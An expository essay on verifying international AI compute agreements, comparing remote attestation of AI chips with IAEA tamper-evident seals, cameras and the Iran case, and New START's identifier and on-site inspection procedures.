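# Tamper-Evident Seals and On-Site Inspection as Complements to Remote Attestation of AI Chips

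## What remote attestation shows, and why owning the hardware weakens it

In remote attestation, a computing device sends over a network a signed report that identifies the device and the software it has loaded. Processor makers developed it so that customers could check a remote machine before trusting it with secrets. AI governance researchers have since proposed using it to help states check each other's compliance with any agreed limits on training and running large AI models. Companies do this work on thousands of specialised processors, or AI chips, such as NVIDIA's H100 graphics processing unit (GPU), and these chips would send the reports.

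*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the two parties to such a check the prover and the verifier. The prover owns and runs the hardware and must show that it is following the rules, and the verifier checks the prover's claims. Attestation is weaker in this setting because the prover has the chip in its own building and can open it, so the verifier depends on a device that the prover controls.

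The designers of nuclear safeguards and arms treaties faced the same problem with uranium and missiles, and they relied on physical checks. A seal is a device that shows whether someone has opened a closure, such as a lid or a door, but does not prevent them from opening it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, relies on seals between inspectors' visits. Equipment is tamper-evident if interference leaves a trace on it, and tamper-resistant if it is hard to interfere with. A unique identifier, or tag, is a mark or physical feature that distinguishes one item from all others of its kind. Chain of custody is an unbroken record of who held an item, where, and under what protection.

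### One attestation, step by step

NVIDIA publishes little about how its GPUs attest. Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed the procedure on an H100 by intercepting traffic between the chip and its driver software (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025). The procedure follows the general scheme in *RFC 9334*, which Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues wrote for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet.

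The procedure starts in the factory, where NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into fuses on each GPU. Nobody can rewrite this key. Whoever holds it can sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. NVIDIA signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine GPU.

Each time the chip starts, it measures its own software by computing a hash, a short number calculated from a file so that any change to the file changes the number. It measures the software in layers. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, a program in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then hashes the core of the operating system. The H100 also mixes its fused secret with measurements of its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) to derive a second key, the attestation key, which therefore depends on both the chip and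 the firmware. The fused key signs a certificate for the attestation key.

The verifier now sends a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once, as a challenge. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the GPU puts the nonce in its report and signs the whole report with the attestation key. Since nobody could have known the nonce beforehand, the GPU must have signed the report after the verifier sent the challenge. Without the nonce, a prover could save a report from a time when it was complying and resend it whenever someone asked.

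The H100's report holds 64 records, each with the hash of one component or configuration setting, and a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier first checks the chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own stored copy of the root, so that a corrupted driver cannot supply a false one, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. Then it downloads the reference values, which are signed files of the hashes NVIDIA expects for those versions, and compares them with the report record by record. If any record doesn't match, the verifier classifies the GPU as not being in the expected state.

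All of this concerns the GPU's firmware and settings. The AI program starts on an ordinary processor (CPU) beside the GPU, so a verifier who cares about the program also needs a report from the CPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that combines an Intel CPU's report with NVIDIA's. Even together, the reports don't show what the program does, because a measurement "is identity, not behavior" (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, *AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). If the software contains a hidden function, the report will still contain the software's correct hash. Someone has to examine the program beforehand and decide whether its hash belongs on the approved list.

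### A design for cloud customers

Commercial products that include attestation are called confidential computing, and they are designed to protect a customer who rents a machine in someone else's data center. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, encrypts the customer's memory with a key that is kept from the hypervisor, the program the cloud company uses to divide one machine among many customers. The customer uses attestation to check that this protection is on and that the right software is running inside it.

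Asad and colleagues' design explicitly assumes that the cloud company may be untrustworthy as operator of the hypervisor but, as keeper of the building, will not mount invasive physical attacks on running machines. This division is odd but reasonable enough for a cloud customer, because the company has a business to lose and would gain little from taking apart its own servers to read one customer's data.

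In arms control, the prover chooses the software, controls the building and benefits from a false report. Birkholz and colleagues note that in many uses a device's owner must not be able to extract its keys, because an owner who had them could forge reports. The commercial designs do not guarantee that an owner with a laboratory cannot extract them. Gu and colleagues list sophisticated physical attacks as outside the scope of NVIDIA's protections. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), a response to a report of one physical attack, announces no fix because the attack falls outside the product's published threat model, the list of attacks it is designed to resist. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on attacks of this kind. However, according to Asad and colleagues, AMD responded to an earlier class of physical attacks by adding a start-up check, and the attestation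 report records its completion.

### Four failures

An owner-adversary is a prover that is willing to cheat and has unlimited physical access to its own hardware, and possibly a state's resources. Attestation can fail against such an owner in four ways.

1. The owner extracts the signing key or otherwise forges the report. With the key, it can sign whatever measurements the verifier hopes to see, and every certificate will check out. Researchers with physical access to machines have broken commercial protections of this kind.

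2. The owner alters, moves or replaces the genuine chip. A valid signature shows that a certain key took part in the exchange. It is no evidence of what else the owner has attached to the chip, or of which building the chip is in. Timing gives a rough check on location: no signal outruns light, so a reply that arrives within a millisecond comes from a key at most about 150 kilometres away. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates this method as feasible in the near term.

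3. The chip runs unmeasured work when it is not attesting. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines hardware attestation as signed evidence of a component's identity, configuration and operating state, but the evidence of operating state covers only a moment. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the values in a report may date from start-up, long before the signature, and that the device's state can change immediately afterwards. NVIDIA's confidential mode is also a setting, and the owner can restart the GPU without it.

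4. The owner never declares other chips. Attestation covers only the devices that the prover connects, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect the search for hidden chips to break down before the rest of an agreement does.

Even if nobody could extract a chip's key, failures 3 and 4 would remain, because an owner can switch a feature off or keep a chip in a warehouse without breaking any cryptography. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) sketch a remedy for failure 3 inside the chip that depends on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. If secure boot were permanent, that software could sign a certificate for every job the chip runs, and the prover could not leave one out. The software would also have to recognise models and data that the prover had disguised,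 which is still an unsolved technical problem.

Baker and colleagues ask that secure boot be at least tamper-evident, even if it can be broken. They add that inspectors would then have to examine chips at random for signs of tampering. Whether this weaker standard is enough depends on the kind of cheater the verifier faces.

### The cheater who must stay hidden

Cryptographers have a model for this, the covert adversary, which will cheat only if it expects not to be caught. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) proposed it for protocols in which several parties compute something together from private data. It falls between the two types that earlier work had mostly assumed, participants who follow the rules but try to learn too much and malicious ones who will do anything. Protections against malicious participants existed but were often too slow to use. Aumann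 and Lindell thought the covert adversary a fair description of much behaviour in business, politics and diplomacy, where those who are caught lose money or reputation.

Their definition uses a deterrence factor ε, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. If a strategy would let an adversary cheat successfully with probability *p*, the honest parties must catch the adversary with probability at least ε × *p*. Cheating can still succeed under this definition, but an attempt carries a known risk of being caught.

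One of their protocols shows where the risk comes from. One party prepares several encrypted copies of a computation. The other opens all but one, picked at random, to see whether they are sound, and uses the copy that stays closed. Someone who spoils one copy out of three gets away with it only if the spoiled copy is the closed one, which happens a third of the time. The protocol also splits each private input into random shares, and this adds a further chance of escape. With *k* copies and *m* shares the deterrence factor comes to

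ε = (1 − 1/*k*) × (1 − 2^(1−*m*)).

Three copies and three shares give ε = 1/2, and ten of each give about 9/10. More copies and shares take more work, so the parties can use just enough to get the deterrence they need.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the idea to AI agreements. Cheating is not worthwhile when the probability of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If a state would lose a hundred times as much from exposure as it would gain from the violation, a detection probability a little above one percent is enough.

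Repetition also helps the verifier when the adversary is covert. A defender against open attacks has to stop every attempt, because an attacker who fails loses nothing and can try another method the next day, whereas a covert adversary has to stay hidden every time. If each violation has an independent one-in-ten chance of discovery, a cheater who commits twenty violations is caught about 88% of the time. A secret training run that occupies thousands of chips for months would give inspectors many chances to detect it.

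That calculation favours the verifier by treating attempts as independent. Cankaya concedes that a state can rehearse an attack in private on copies of the monitoring equipment and use it only once it works reliably, in which case twenty attempts may be no riskier than one. He answers that the attack would still have to get through every layer of defence at once. He also worries that a cheater who can plausibly blame a malfunction has less to fear from detection, since a hash mismatch might come from deliberate evasion, a stray bit flip or a bug in the checking software. The model also assumes that the prover wants to avoid being caught. If a state has decided to leave the agreement openly, tamper evidence only lets the other parties see what has happened.

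### Assessments of the security features in AI chips

Baker and colleagues think verifiers could not currently rely on the chips even to this lower standard. They name six obstacles to confidence in a chip's built-in security.

| Obstacle | What it consists of |
|---|---|
| Mixed track record | Individual researchers on small budgets have got round the security features of leading companies, though some products have improved |
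| Poor security practice | Makers rarely have leading outside experts attack their designs, and leading AI chips lack a module reserved for security |
| Performance against security | Better security can slow a chip or delay its release, and makers have commercial reasons to put speed first |
| Untrusted supply chain | The verifier may distrust the firms that designed and made the chip |
| Untrusted surroundings | Parties the verifier distrusts may control the rooms and networks in which the chip operates |
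| Little scope for repair | Makers can correct some firmware after manufacture, but usually not the hardware |

Track record and security practice depend on how companies behave, which could change, but Baker and colleagues regard the other four obstacles as inherent. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. They also note that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data center GPUs in 2023. Replacing that many flawed chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

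The supply chain obstacle exists even if no one opens a chip. In the H100 procedure, NVIDIA issues the root certificate, runs the revocation service and publishes the reference values. A Chinese verifier checking American data centers would have to trust an American company for all three. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust any commercial vendor to resist pressure from its own government or foreign ones.

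Baker and colleagues conclude that the security features of the then current and next generations of AI chips are unlikely to be robust. They base this on published work and 18 interviews with experts, not on tests of the chips, and they allow that existing features may be secure enough. Their structural argument does not seem to me to depend on resolving that uncertainty. On-chip verification uses the same chip to do the work and to attest to it, so every improvement in security means changing, delaying or replacing an expensive chip. Separate devices, such as network taps that record or hash the data passing over a cable, avoid this problem.

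Other assessments differ more about timing than about what is possible now. Harack and colleagues, writing in the same month, judged that states could not yet verify rules on data center computation but could after about five years of serious effort. In April 2026 Ansari found the gap between commercial attestation and attestation that could withstand a state with physical access "substantial but … narrowing". One of his reservations was that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet cover several GPUs working together, as they must in any large training run. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a newer generation that encrypts the links between GPUs, which weakens that objection but does not protect against an owner who opens the chip.

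Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim for tamper evidence, as IAEA verification does, instead of trying to make chips tamper-proof. Cankaya is less hopeful about any unguarded hardware. He thinks full assurance against tampering by a highly capable state is unlikely in the near future and may never be possible. He would use seals and signing keys only as extra layers in a facility that cameras, sensors or guards watch continuously. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, had already proposed combining attestation with tamper-evident cameras and verifiable access controls across an entire data center.

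*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a cruder option for states that trusted none of this. They could switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the hardware has no power, but they would lose the income from running their existing models.

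## How the IAEA uses seals and cameras

The IAEA cannot keep an inspector at every nuclear plant. It says its staff made more than 3,000 visits and other checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024. Between those visits, the operators held the nuclear material with no inspector present.

The IAEA's basic method is accountancy. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors count items and measure samples to check the declaration. Repeating every measurement on each visit would be slow, so inspectors use seals and cameras to keep earlier measurements valid. Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), training material from an American government laboratory that designs seals, distinguishes accountancy, which establishes that the material is present and in its intended use, from containment and surveillance, which establish that nothing changes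 between inspections. Containment consists of walls, lids and casks, with the seals that close them, and surveillance is observation by people or instruments.

Continuity of knowledge is the verifier's assurance that nothing has changed since its last direct check. Suppose inspectors measure the uranium in a steel cylinder and then seal the cylinder. If they find the same seal unbroken a year later, they can rely on the original measurement without opening the cylinder. If the seal is broken, they have lost continuity and must measure again.

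In *Containment and Surveillance*, a review for European safeguards specialists, Richter points out that the legal agreements give seals and cameras only an auxiliary role. They register anomalies, which do not by themselves establish a diversion. A broken seal shows that someone opened a container, but not that they took anything. In practice the role has grown, because much nuclear material now sits where inspectors cannot reach it to remeasure it, in heavily shielded pipes or in thick-walled casks that operators have no plans to open.

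The IAEA can estimate the probability that it would detect a diversion where inspectors measure regularly, although Richter notes that this probability falls as the amount of material grows. Nobody can calculate the probability where inspectors rely on seals and cameras alone, as they do at a cask store. The argument that a covert adversary is deterred when detection is likely enough therefore depends on an unknown probability at such a store.

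### A metal seal, from Vienna and back

The IAEA's standard seal since the 1960s has been a small copper and brass capsule that closes on a loop of wire. It began as a modified version of a seal used by the US Internal Revenue Service.

Before a seal goes into the field, staff give it a number, scratch a random pattern by hand on its inside surfaces and record the pattern. At the plant, the inspector passes a wire through the lid or hatch, brings both ends into the base of the seal and snaps on the cap, which hides the scratches.

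The IAEA's *Safeguarding the Future*, a 2020 call for better seal designs, describes the problem as closing a container, returning three years later and knowing whether anyone has opened it. When inspectors return, they check the wire and the container for damage, cut the wire, fit a new seal and take the old one to Vienna. Staff there compare the scratches inside the old seal with the recorded pattern.

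*Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) explains that a seal must have an identity nobody can reproduce, so that a counterfeit fails the check, and must show whether anyone has removed and replaced the wire. The scratches establish the seal's identity, and the condition of the wire and the capsule establishes its integrity. An inspector needs to check both, because an intact seal could be a counterfeit and a genuine one could have been opened and closed again. A chip's signing key establishes the chip's identity but not its integrity.

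The metal seal is cheap and robust and needs no power. Its main drawback is that it has to be sent to Vienna to be checked. By the time anyone discovers a false pattern, the inspector has left the plant, and the container has been under a new seal since the visit. The workload is also large. In 2020 the IAEA was distributing and verifying more than 15,000 of these seals a year.

### Checking a seal on the spot

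The metal seal was never the only one. Sandia's overview gives approximate yearly use for the main types at the time.

| Seal | Yearly use | Typical job | Where inspectors check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | 18,000 | Containers, hatches and equipment | Vienna |
| Adhesive paper | 12,000 | Closures lasting 24 hours or less | On site |
| VACOSS (electronic) | 1,500 | Closures that people open regularly | On site or remotely |
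| Cobra (fibre-optic) | 1,200 | Loops that must stay in place after the check | On site |

Inspectors can check a Cobra seal without removing it. Its loop is a bundle of optical fibres instead of a metal wire. When the inspector closes the seal, a blade cuts into the bundle and blocks some of the strands, and nobody can choose which ones. Light passing through the loop then forms a pattern unique to that seal, which the inspector photographs. If a second photograph taken on the next visit matches the first, this indicates that the seal is the original and has not been tampered with. The Cobra seal costs more than a metal seal, takes longer to install and is sensitive to radiation.

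Electronic seals added a record of when they were opened. VACOSS, which a German research centre developed and the IAEA adopted after 1990, monitors a fibre-optic loop and records the date, time and duration of each opening. An operator can open a sealed storage area for legitimate work, and the inspector can later compare the log with the operator's account. VACOSS could store only ten events. In 1998 the IAEA asked for a successor that could store 1,000, run for more than two years on its batteries and authenticate all its data cryptographically. The replacement, EOSS, has two compartments, so technicians can reach the batteries and connectors without exposing the security-sensitive parts.

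Some later seals report by radio. Sandia's Remotely Monitored Sealing Array sends encrypted messages if anyone opens the fibre loop, along with routine messages to show that it is still working. Inspectors therefore learn of an opening promptly and spend less time near radioactive material (Hymel, *Material Sealing and Monitoring*, 2014). But electronic seals cost more, need equipment to read them and may need maintenance. The IAEA's newest model had reached eight facilities in four states by mid-2025 (IAEA, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards*, 2025).

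An electronic seal resembles an attesting chip in that it sits in a building belonging to the party being inspected, holds a cryptographic key and reports on its own condition. But the IAEA controls the seal's design. It sets the requirements, approves the model and encloses the sensitive parts in a case meant to show tampering. It can also replace a doubtful seal without disturbing the plant. A verifier has none of these advantages with an H100 that the prover bought for its own use.

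The IAEA also wanted a simple seal, without batteries, that inspectors could check on the spot. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird et al., 2021) describes the difficulty of balancing cost, security and ease of use when replacing a device that had become part of safeguards culture. The result was the field verifiable passive seal, which the IAEA demonstrated in 2022. It is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, is no larger than a coin and needs no tools to attach. Its makers etch the components with patterns that nobody should be able to replicate without detection. The inspector checks the seal with a handheld reader, which compares it with reference images and retrieves the record of who attached it, where and when.

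*Nuclear Verification*, a chapter of the IAEA's annual report for 2022, describes twelve months of development work on the new seal, including destructive tests and assessments of thousands of variations. The changeover has taken longer, and in August 2025 the new seal was still "gradually" replacing the metal one, which the IAEA had adopted almost sixty years earlier. The new seal is still passive, so the IAEA can't get any information from it until an inspector arrives with a reader.

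### Containers and cameras

A seal protects only the closure it is attached to. If someone can get into the container through the back, the condition of the seal on the front doesn't matter. Sandia's overview says that the container is as important as the seal and that the subject still gets too little attention. Part of the trouble is that the plant owns and specifies the casks and drums, so inspectors have to verify containers they didn't choose.

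An instrument that induces small electric currents in a metal container can fingerprint it by recording the natural variations in its walls and welds. Any later cutting, drilling or welding would alter the reading. In 2024, inspectors used a laser mapping system to verify casks of spent fuel in Canada. The IAEA has also installed laser curtains at five facilities to detect anyone entering a storage area, so inspectors do not have to seal every cask.

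Cameras cover movements that seals cannot, such as a crane lifting fuel out of a pond. The interval between pictures must be shorter than the fastest possible removal would take, and the moving item must appear in two pictures so that the inspector can see which way it went.

This was hard to do with film. Richter records that later models of the IAEA's Minolta cameras held 7,200 frames. Spread evenly over three months, that is one picture every 18 minutes, so a quicker removal could have happened between two frames. Inspectors sometimes developed the film in their hotel bathtubs. Video produced far more pictures, and it became hard to find time to review them. A camera that records only when the scene changes can reduce the amount to review by a factor of up to 20. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised deep-learning software to help review images from seven Canadian facilities.

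Cameras work best in storage areas where little happens. In a busy workshop, many innocent movements could look like a removal, so the inspector must match the pictures against the operator's declared activities. Cameras can also help with surprise inspections, where up to two hours could pass between the announcement and the inspectors' arrival at the spot they wanted to check. Sandia and the Brazilian-Argentine safeguards agency designed a video system with a short interval between pictures to cover that gap.

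The cameras need protection too, because they stay in the operator's building for months. The IAEA puts seals on its own equipment, and Sandia advises authenticating data inside the sensor, within a tamper-indicating enclosure. Ordinary commercial equipment can then transmit the data, because a change in transit would be detectable.

At the end of 2022 the IAEA had 1,414 cameras operating or ready at 238 facilities in 35 states, and it collected 1,782 streams of monitoring data remotely. Its staff spent 14,100 days in the field that year, and in 2021 they verified 27,900 seals. By mid-2025 its register of safeguards equipment and other assets in active use listed about 55,600 items, which had cost more than €259 million. The IAEA reports that its surveillance systems, electronic seals and other field instruments are available more than 99.9% of the time, but that figure counts technical failures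 and doesn't measure how well the equipment would resist deliberate cheating.

### The Puck tests

Most laboratory work on seals aims to make tampering more obvious. Sandia's Puck, a plastic disc 30 millimetres across and 15 high, is an instructive attempt because White and colleagues published its failures in detail.

The Puck contains L-DOPA, a colourless chemical that forms a dark, melanin-like substance when it meets oxygen in an alkaline solution. The designers soaked coloured water-absorbing beads in such a solution, chopped them in a blender and mixed the pieces with silicone, which lets oxygen through. They then sealed the mixture in a transparent, airtight, 3D-printed shell. The random arrangement of bead pieces identifies each Puck. If someone breaks the shell, air enters and the whole interior irreversibly turns from multicoloured to black.

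The wire is the difficult part of a loop seal because it has to enter at installation without letting in air. It therefore passes through rubbery plugs, and small teeth then hold it in place, as in a cable tie. If anyone pulls hard enough to drag the wire out, an internal cone collapses and lets in air. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (Smartt, Corbin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in early trials, a plug without an epoxy coating let oxygen through.

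White and colleagues assembled 83 Pucks of the version they chose for testing. Five gave false alarms, turning black without any tampering. One did so when the team took it out of the air-free box in which they had built it, and four did so after the team inserted wires. Removing the wire turned the seals black, as intended.

False alarms at installation would probably be little more than a nuisance for an inspector. Most of those the team saw during development appeared within two hours, so the inspector could replace the seal before leaving.

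The IAEA had asked for seals that survive a 1.2-metre fall and a person's footstep. Pucks showed no damage after falls of up to 3 metres or under a load of 350 pounds (about 160 kilograms). The IAEA also wanted the seals to withstand temperatures between −50 and +150 °C for up to three years. The team tested them under much milder conditions, for up to four days at −30 to +70 °C, and the seals at 55 and 70 °C visibly darkened. Ultraviolet light had a similar effect over 500 hours. The darkened seals still worked, turning fully black within an hour or two when someone drilled into them.

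For the radiation test, the team left eight Pucks near a neutron source for 12 days. The Pucks in side chambers about 15 to 20 centimetres away looked like an unexposed seal and still reacted to drilling within half an hour. Those touching the source turned so black that drilling made no visible difference.

The most serious problem was that Pucks also darkened with age at room temperature. After three to four months, some were dark enough for an inspector to mistake them for tampered seals. The team built 85 more, five each of 17 variations, changing the number of plugs and the filling and coating some plugs with clear nail polish. Every Puck with plugs aged significantly, and none did much better than the original design. Only those without plugs still looked fresh after four months, but they cannot take a wire. White and colleagues suspect that the plug material dries out, becomes porous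 and lets in traces of air. They were looking for another material.

This fault is worse than a false alarm at installation because it appears while the inspector is away. A seal that blackens by itself would send inspectors to remeasure material that nobody had touched. It would also give a cheater an innocent explanation for a black seal, which is Cankaya's concern about malfunctions. Until someone finds a better plug, the Puck cannot replace the metal seal, which may have to stay in place for years.

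### When someone can defeat the seal

In *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory study, Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) reported that they had defeated every seal they tested and that a seal's price was a poor guide to its effectiveness. This result is in tension with Hymel's argument that the sophistication of electronic seals makes an attack more complex. Johnston and colleagues argued that simple changes to a seal or to how people use it can greatly improve detection, but complained that users almost never make them. They did not conclude that seals are useless, and their results do not imply it.

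Regular replacement is one such practice, and White and colleagues give two reasons for it. An adversary has more time to plan an attack on a particular seal, and to profit from an opened container, the longer that seal stays in place, and more time to exploit any weakness it has found in a design the longer that design stays in service. The IAEA does well at replacing individual metal seals, which its inspectors do whenever they check them, but poorly at replacing designs, having kept one basic design in service since the 1960s.

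Better procedures and training also help, because a seal works only if the person checking it knows what to look for. New IAEA inspectors take a six-month introductory course of ten modules, which includes inspection exercises. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA held 34 of its 78 safeguards training sessions outside Vienna, mainly at nuclear facilities, where inspectors can practise in realistic conditions. Only eleven new inspectors completed the introductory course that year.

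Inspectors need not depend on a seal alone. At a storage site in Brazil, the IAEA has approved a system of dual containment and surveillance, and elsewhere an electronic seal can trigger a camera. Someone who can defeat the seal must then also avoid appearing in the pictures, and the amount of material must still match the records if inspectors decide to measure it. The benefit depends on the layers failing for different reasons. A second seal of the same design would add little against an adversary who had learned to defeat the first, and a camera would add nothing if nobody reviewed its pictures.

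These layers apply only to material that the IAEA knows about. In 2024, 137 states had accepted both comprehensive safeguards and an additional protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access. The IAEA concluded that *all* nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 75 of these states. For 61 others, it could draw that conclusion only about the material they had declared.

### Iran and the loss of continuity

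Monitoring with seals and cameras depends on the inspected state leaving the equipment in place and letting inspectors return. In January 2016 the IAEA began monitoring Iran's commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal, which went beyond ordinary safeguards. Iran stopped carrying out those commitments in February 2021, and inspectors lost access to the workshops that made and assembled centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In June 2022 Iran removed all surveillance and monitoring equipment the IAEA had installed under the deal.

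The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, certain centrifuge parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and that it would not be able to restore that continuity. Iran did not have to defeat any seals to cause this loss. Inspectors could go back and count every centrifuge that Iran showed them, but they would not know how many it had made while they had no record of production.

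Ordinary safeguards on the uranium continued until June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The IAEA estimated that Iran's stockpile on 13 June included 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of that amount. The IAEA (2025) aims to detect the diversion of roughly a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month.

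A year later, the IAEA could not state the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that the agency lost continuity of knowledge over all previously declared material at the affected sites. Satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the enriched uranium. The IAEA asked for access to check the material, and Iran responded by citing the military attacks on the site.

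Inspectors may be able to partly reverse this second loss by weighing and sampling the uranium, if they are allowed to reach it. But if they found less than 440.9 kilograms, they would have trouble telling how much of the missing uranium Iran had moved and how much the bombing had buried or dispersed. Unbroken seals and a continuous camera record could at least have helped them narrow down the possibilities.

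During the war in Ukraine, the IAEA says, cameras, electronic seals and other unattended instruments were vital to maintaining continuity of knowledge at facilities that inspectors had difficulty reaching. Such instruments can substitute for inspectors for a time, as long as they keep running and inspectors can obtain their data.

Iran declared one more enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day, and they have never seen the plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Without a first inspection, the agency has no continuity of knowledge to restore there.

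Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power station in September 2026, but Iran still kept them out of the bombed sites. In November, Iran told the IAEA that talks on resuming inspections could not go ahead while the United States was threatening further attacks, according to the Associated Press article *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

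## How New START and earlier treaties used identifiers and inspectors

The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear missiles for decades without an agency like the IAEA. Seals were of limited use because the missiles were in service, and crews had to move and maintain them. Instead, each side declared where its missiles were, and the other sent inspectors at short notice to check part of the declaration.

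New START, which took effect in February 2011, was the last treaty of this kind. It limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 missile launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The limits covered submarine-launched missiles and intercontinental missiles based in silos or on mobile launchers. Both countries met the limits by February 2018, according to *The New START Treaty* (2019), a Congressional Research Service briefing for American legislators.

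### The database, the notifications and the satellites

Each side gave the other a database of the numbers, types and locations of its missiles, launchers and bombers. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group that favours such treaties, both sides updated their databases every six months and sent notifications of changes in between.

If Russia took a missile out of its silo for repair, the missile and the silo both became "non-deployed", and Russia had five days to notify the United States. American satellites might already have photographed the work at the silo. Inspectors who later visited the repair shop could read the missile's unique identifier and compare it with the database. To go undetected, a false entry had to match the notifications, the satellite pictures and whatever the inspectors found.

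Satellite operators also learned from notifications where to look. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, written for the Senate, gives the example of solid-fuelled missiles, which each side had to announce 48 hours before they left the factory. But satellite images cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile's nose or the number on a missile in a shed, so the treaty also needed inspectors.

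Under New START, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases for deployed missiles, submarines and bombers. The other eight were Type Two inspections, at places such as storage depots, repair shops, test ranges and sites where a country had destroyed or converted weapons.

One Type Two procedure did use seals. The United States kept mothballed bombers at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona, and they still counted as deployed. Russian inspectors could check the seals on all the weapons bays but could look inside only three of the bombers, plus any with a damaged seal.

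### A Type One inspection

The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* sets out the procedure down to the number of torches. An American visit to a Russian base with missiles in silos would have gone as follows.

An American team of up to ten inspectors, drawn from a list of at most 300 names that Russia had already seen, landed at one of two agreed airports. At least two of them had to speak Russian. Russian escorts examined their equipment, which included tape measures, compasses, pocket calculators and 100 uniquely identifiable seals, and could impound anything that might serve a purpose other than inspection. The inspectors could not use their own camera, but they could have an escort photograph anything doubtful with a Russian one.

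Within four hours of landing, the team leader named the base in writing. Russia then had one hour to impose a freeze there. During the freeze, it could not remove missiles, mobile launchers, or any container or closed vehicle big enough to hold a missile. Crews could not open closed silo doors or start work on the warheads. Without the freeze, Russia could have removed something before the inspectors arrived, because it had up to 24 hours to bring them to the base.

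A base could also be half empty for innocent reasons. If fewer than half of its deployed missiles were present, the inspection team's leader could choose another base, or go home without using up one of the year's inspections.

At the base, the escorts had an hour to give a safety briefing and a written declaration of how many re-entry vehicles each deployed missile carried. A re-entry vehicle is the cone that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere, and the treaty counted each one as a warhead. The lead inspector chose one missile for a count only after receiving these figures, so Russia had to commit to a number for every missile before it knew which one the Americans would check. Aumann and Lindell's protocol for covert adversaries depends on the same order of steps.

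The inspectors then had to confirm they were at the right silo. Russia supplied two satellite navigation receivers, which the Americans had tested at known points near the airport and sealed in a case. The reading had to match the silo's declared position to within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, or about 370 metres north to south. The inspectors could also read the missile's identifier, which Russia had to copy on or near the launcher.

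Inspectors watched from a spot normally no more than 50 metres away as the crew opened the silo and removed the missile's front section, which carries the re-entry vehicles. Each member of a small group of inspectors could look into the silo for up to three minutes to confirm that the whole front section had come off. The team could follow the vehicle that carried the section away and keep it in sight throughout.

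The crew prepared the missile's front section for viewing out of the inspectors' sight. The inspectors searched the room beforehand and watched or sealed the exits during the work. Russia could cover each re-entry vehicle to hide its design, provided the inspectors could still count the vehicles. If the covers were rigid, the inspectors could measure them first, presumably to check that none was big enough to hide two vehicles. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to view the front section from no more than five metres away. The inspectors compared the count with Russia's figure for that missile and searched the room again for re-entry vehicles the crew might have removed.

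A front section can also carry objects that are not weapons, such as ballast or decoys. If Russia said that an object was non-nuclear, it had to demonstrate this to the inspectors' satisfaction, and it could choose to do so with a neutron detector. Whichever side supplied the detector, the other could examine it beforehand. The escorts took two readings of the natural background at least 50 metres from the missile and averaged them. If the average was *b*, the threshold was

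*b* + 4√*b*, rounded up to a whole number.

With a background of 100 counts, the threshold was 140. The escorts then took two readings close to the object, at a point the inspectors chose. If the average of the two readings was no higher than the threshold, the object counted as non-nuclear. Random counts around an average of *b* typically vary by about √*b*. The threshold was four times that amount above the background, so an object that emitted no neutrons would exceed it by chance only about once in 30,000 tests. The inspectors learned whether the object passed, but very little about what it was.

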